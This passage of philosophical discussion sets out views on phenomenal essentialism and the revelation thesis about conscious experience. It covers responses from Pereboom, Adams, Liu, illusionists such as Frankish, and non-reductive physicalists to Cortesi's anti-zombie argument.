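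If Pereboom is right, an experience could seem to have a non-physical nature without having one, and phenomenal essentialism would be false. Adams finds the examples unpersuasive. The student and the child may have felt exactly what they seemed to feel and misjudged its cause or miscategorised it. People also tend to adjust their judgements to what they think others believe. And confusing cold with pain is a much smaller mistake than the one physicalists need, which would affect everything we introspect. Cortesi can accept the examples, because he already allows for false beliefs about experiences. Pereboom presents his proposal only as an open possibility, so it may weaken our confidence in phenomenal essentialism without giving us a positive reason to reject it.

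Adams suggests a less drastic view, even though he is more sympathetic to panpsychism than to physicalism. He believes felt qualities are just as they present themselves, but he denies that they represent themselves as having any particular nature. Representing them that way takes concepts and judgements, which can be wrong. On his view, knowing a feeling by having it is different from knowing a truth about it. Liu, by contrast, thinks revelation does give us knowledge of a truth. Someone looking at a calm blue sea may only be able to say that the experience is like "that", but on the revelation view the word stands for a rich understanding of what the experience is. If Adams is right, physicalists can agree with everything Cortesi says about how pain feels and still deny that we know its essence just by feeling it.

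Illusionists go further than Pereboom and hold that introspection makes us believe in felt qualities that nothing has, so there is no essence to reveal. Frankish came to defend this view after his work on anti-zombies, and Cortesi sets it aside by assuming that consciousness is real. Illusionism avoids the dilemma but changes the conclusion of the anti-zombie argument. If Q is the claim that someone has felt qualities in the sense illusionists reject, then Q is false, and a true description of our physics cannot entail it. Illusionists can claim only that physics entails consciousness in some other sense, such as a functional one.

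Non-reductive physicalists can accept both felt qualities and phenomenal essentialism. They can hold that a pain is entirely phenomenal and distinct from the physical, but depends wholly on it. Cortesi leaves this option open, although strong grounding of this kind is still hard to combine with a priori entailment.
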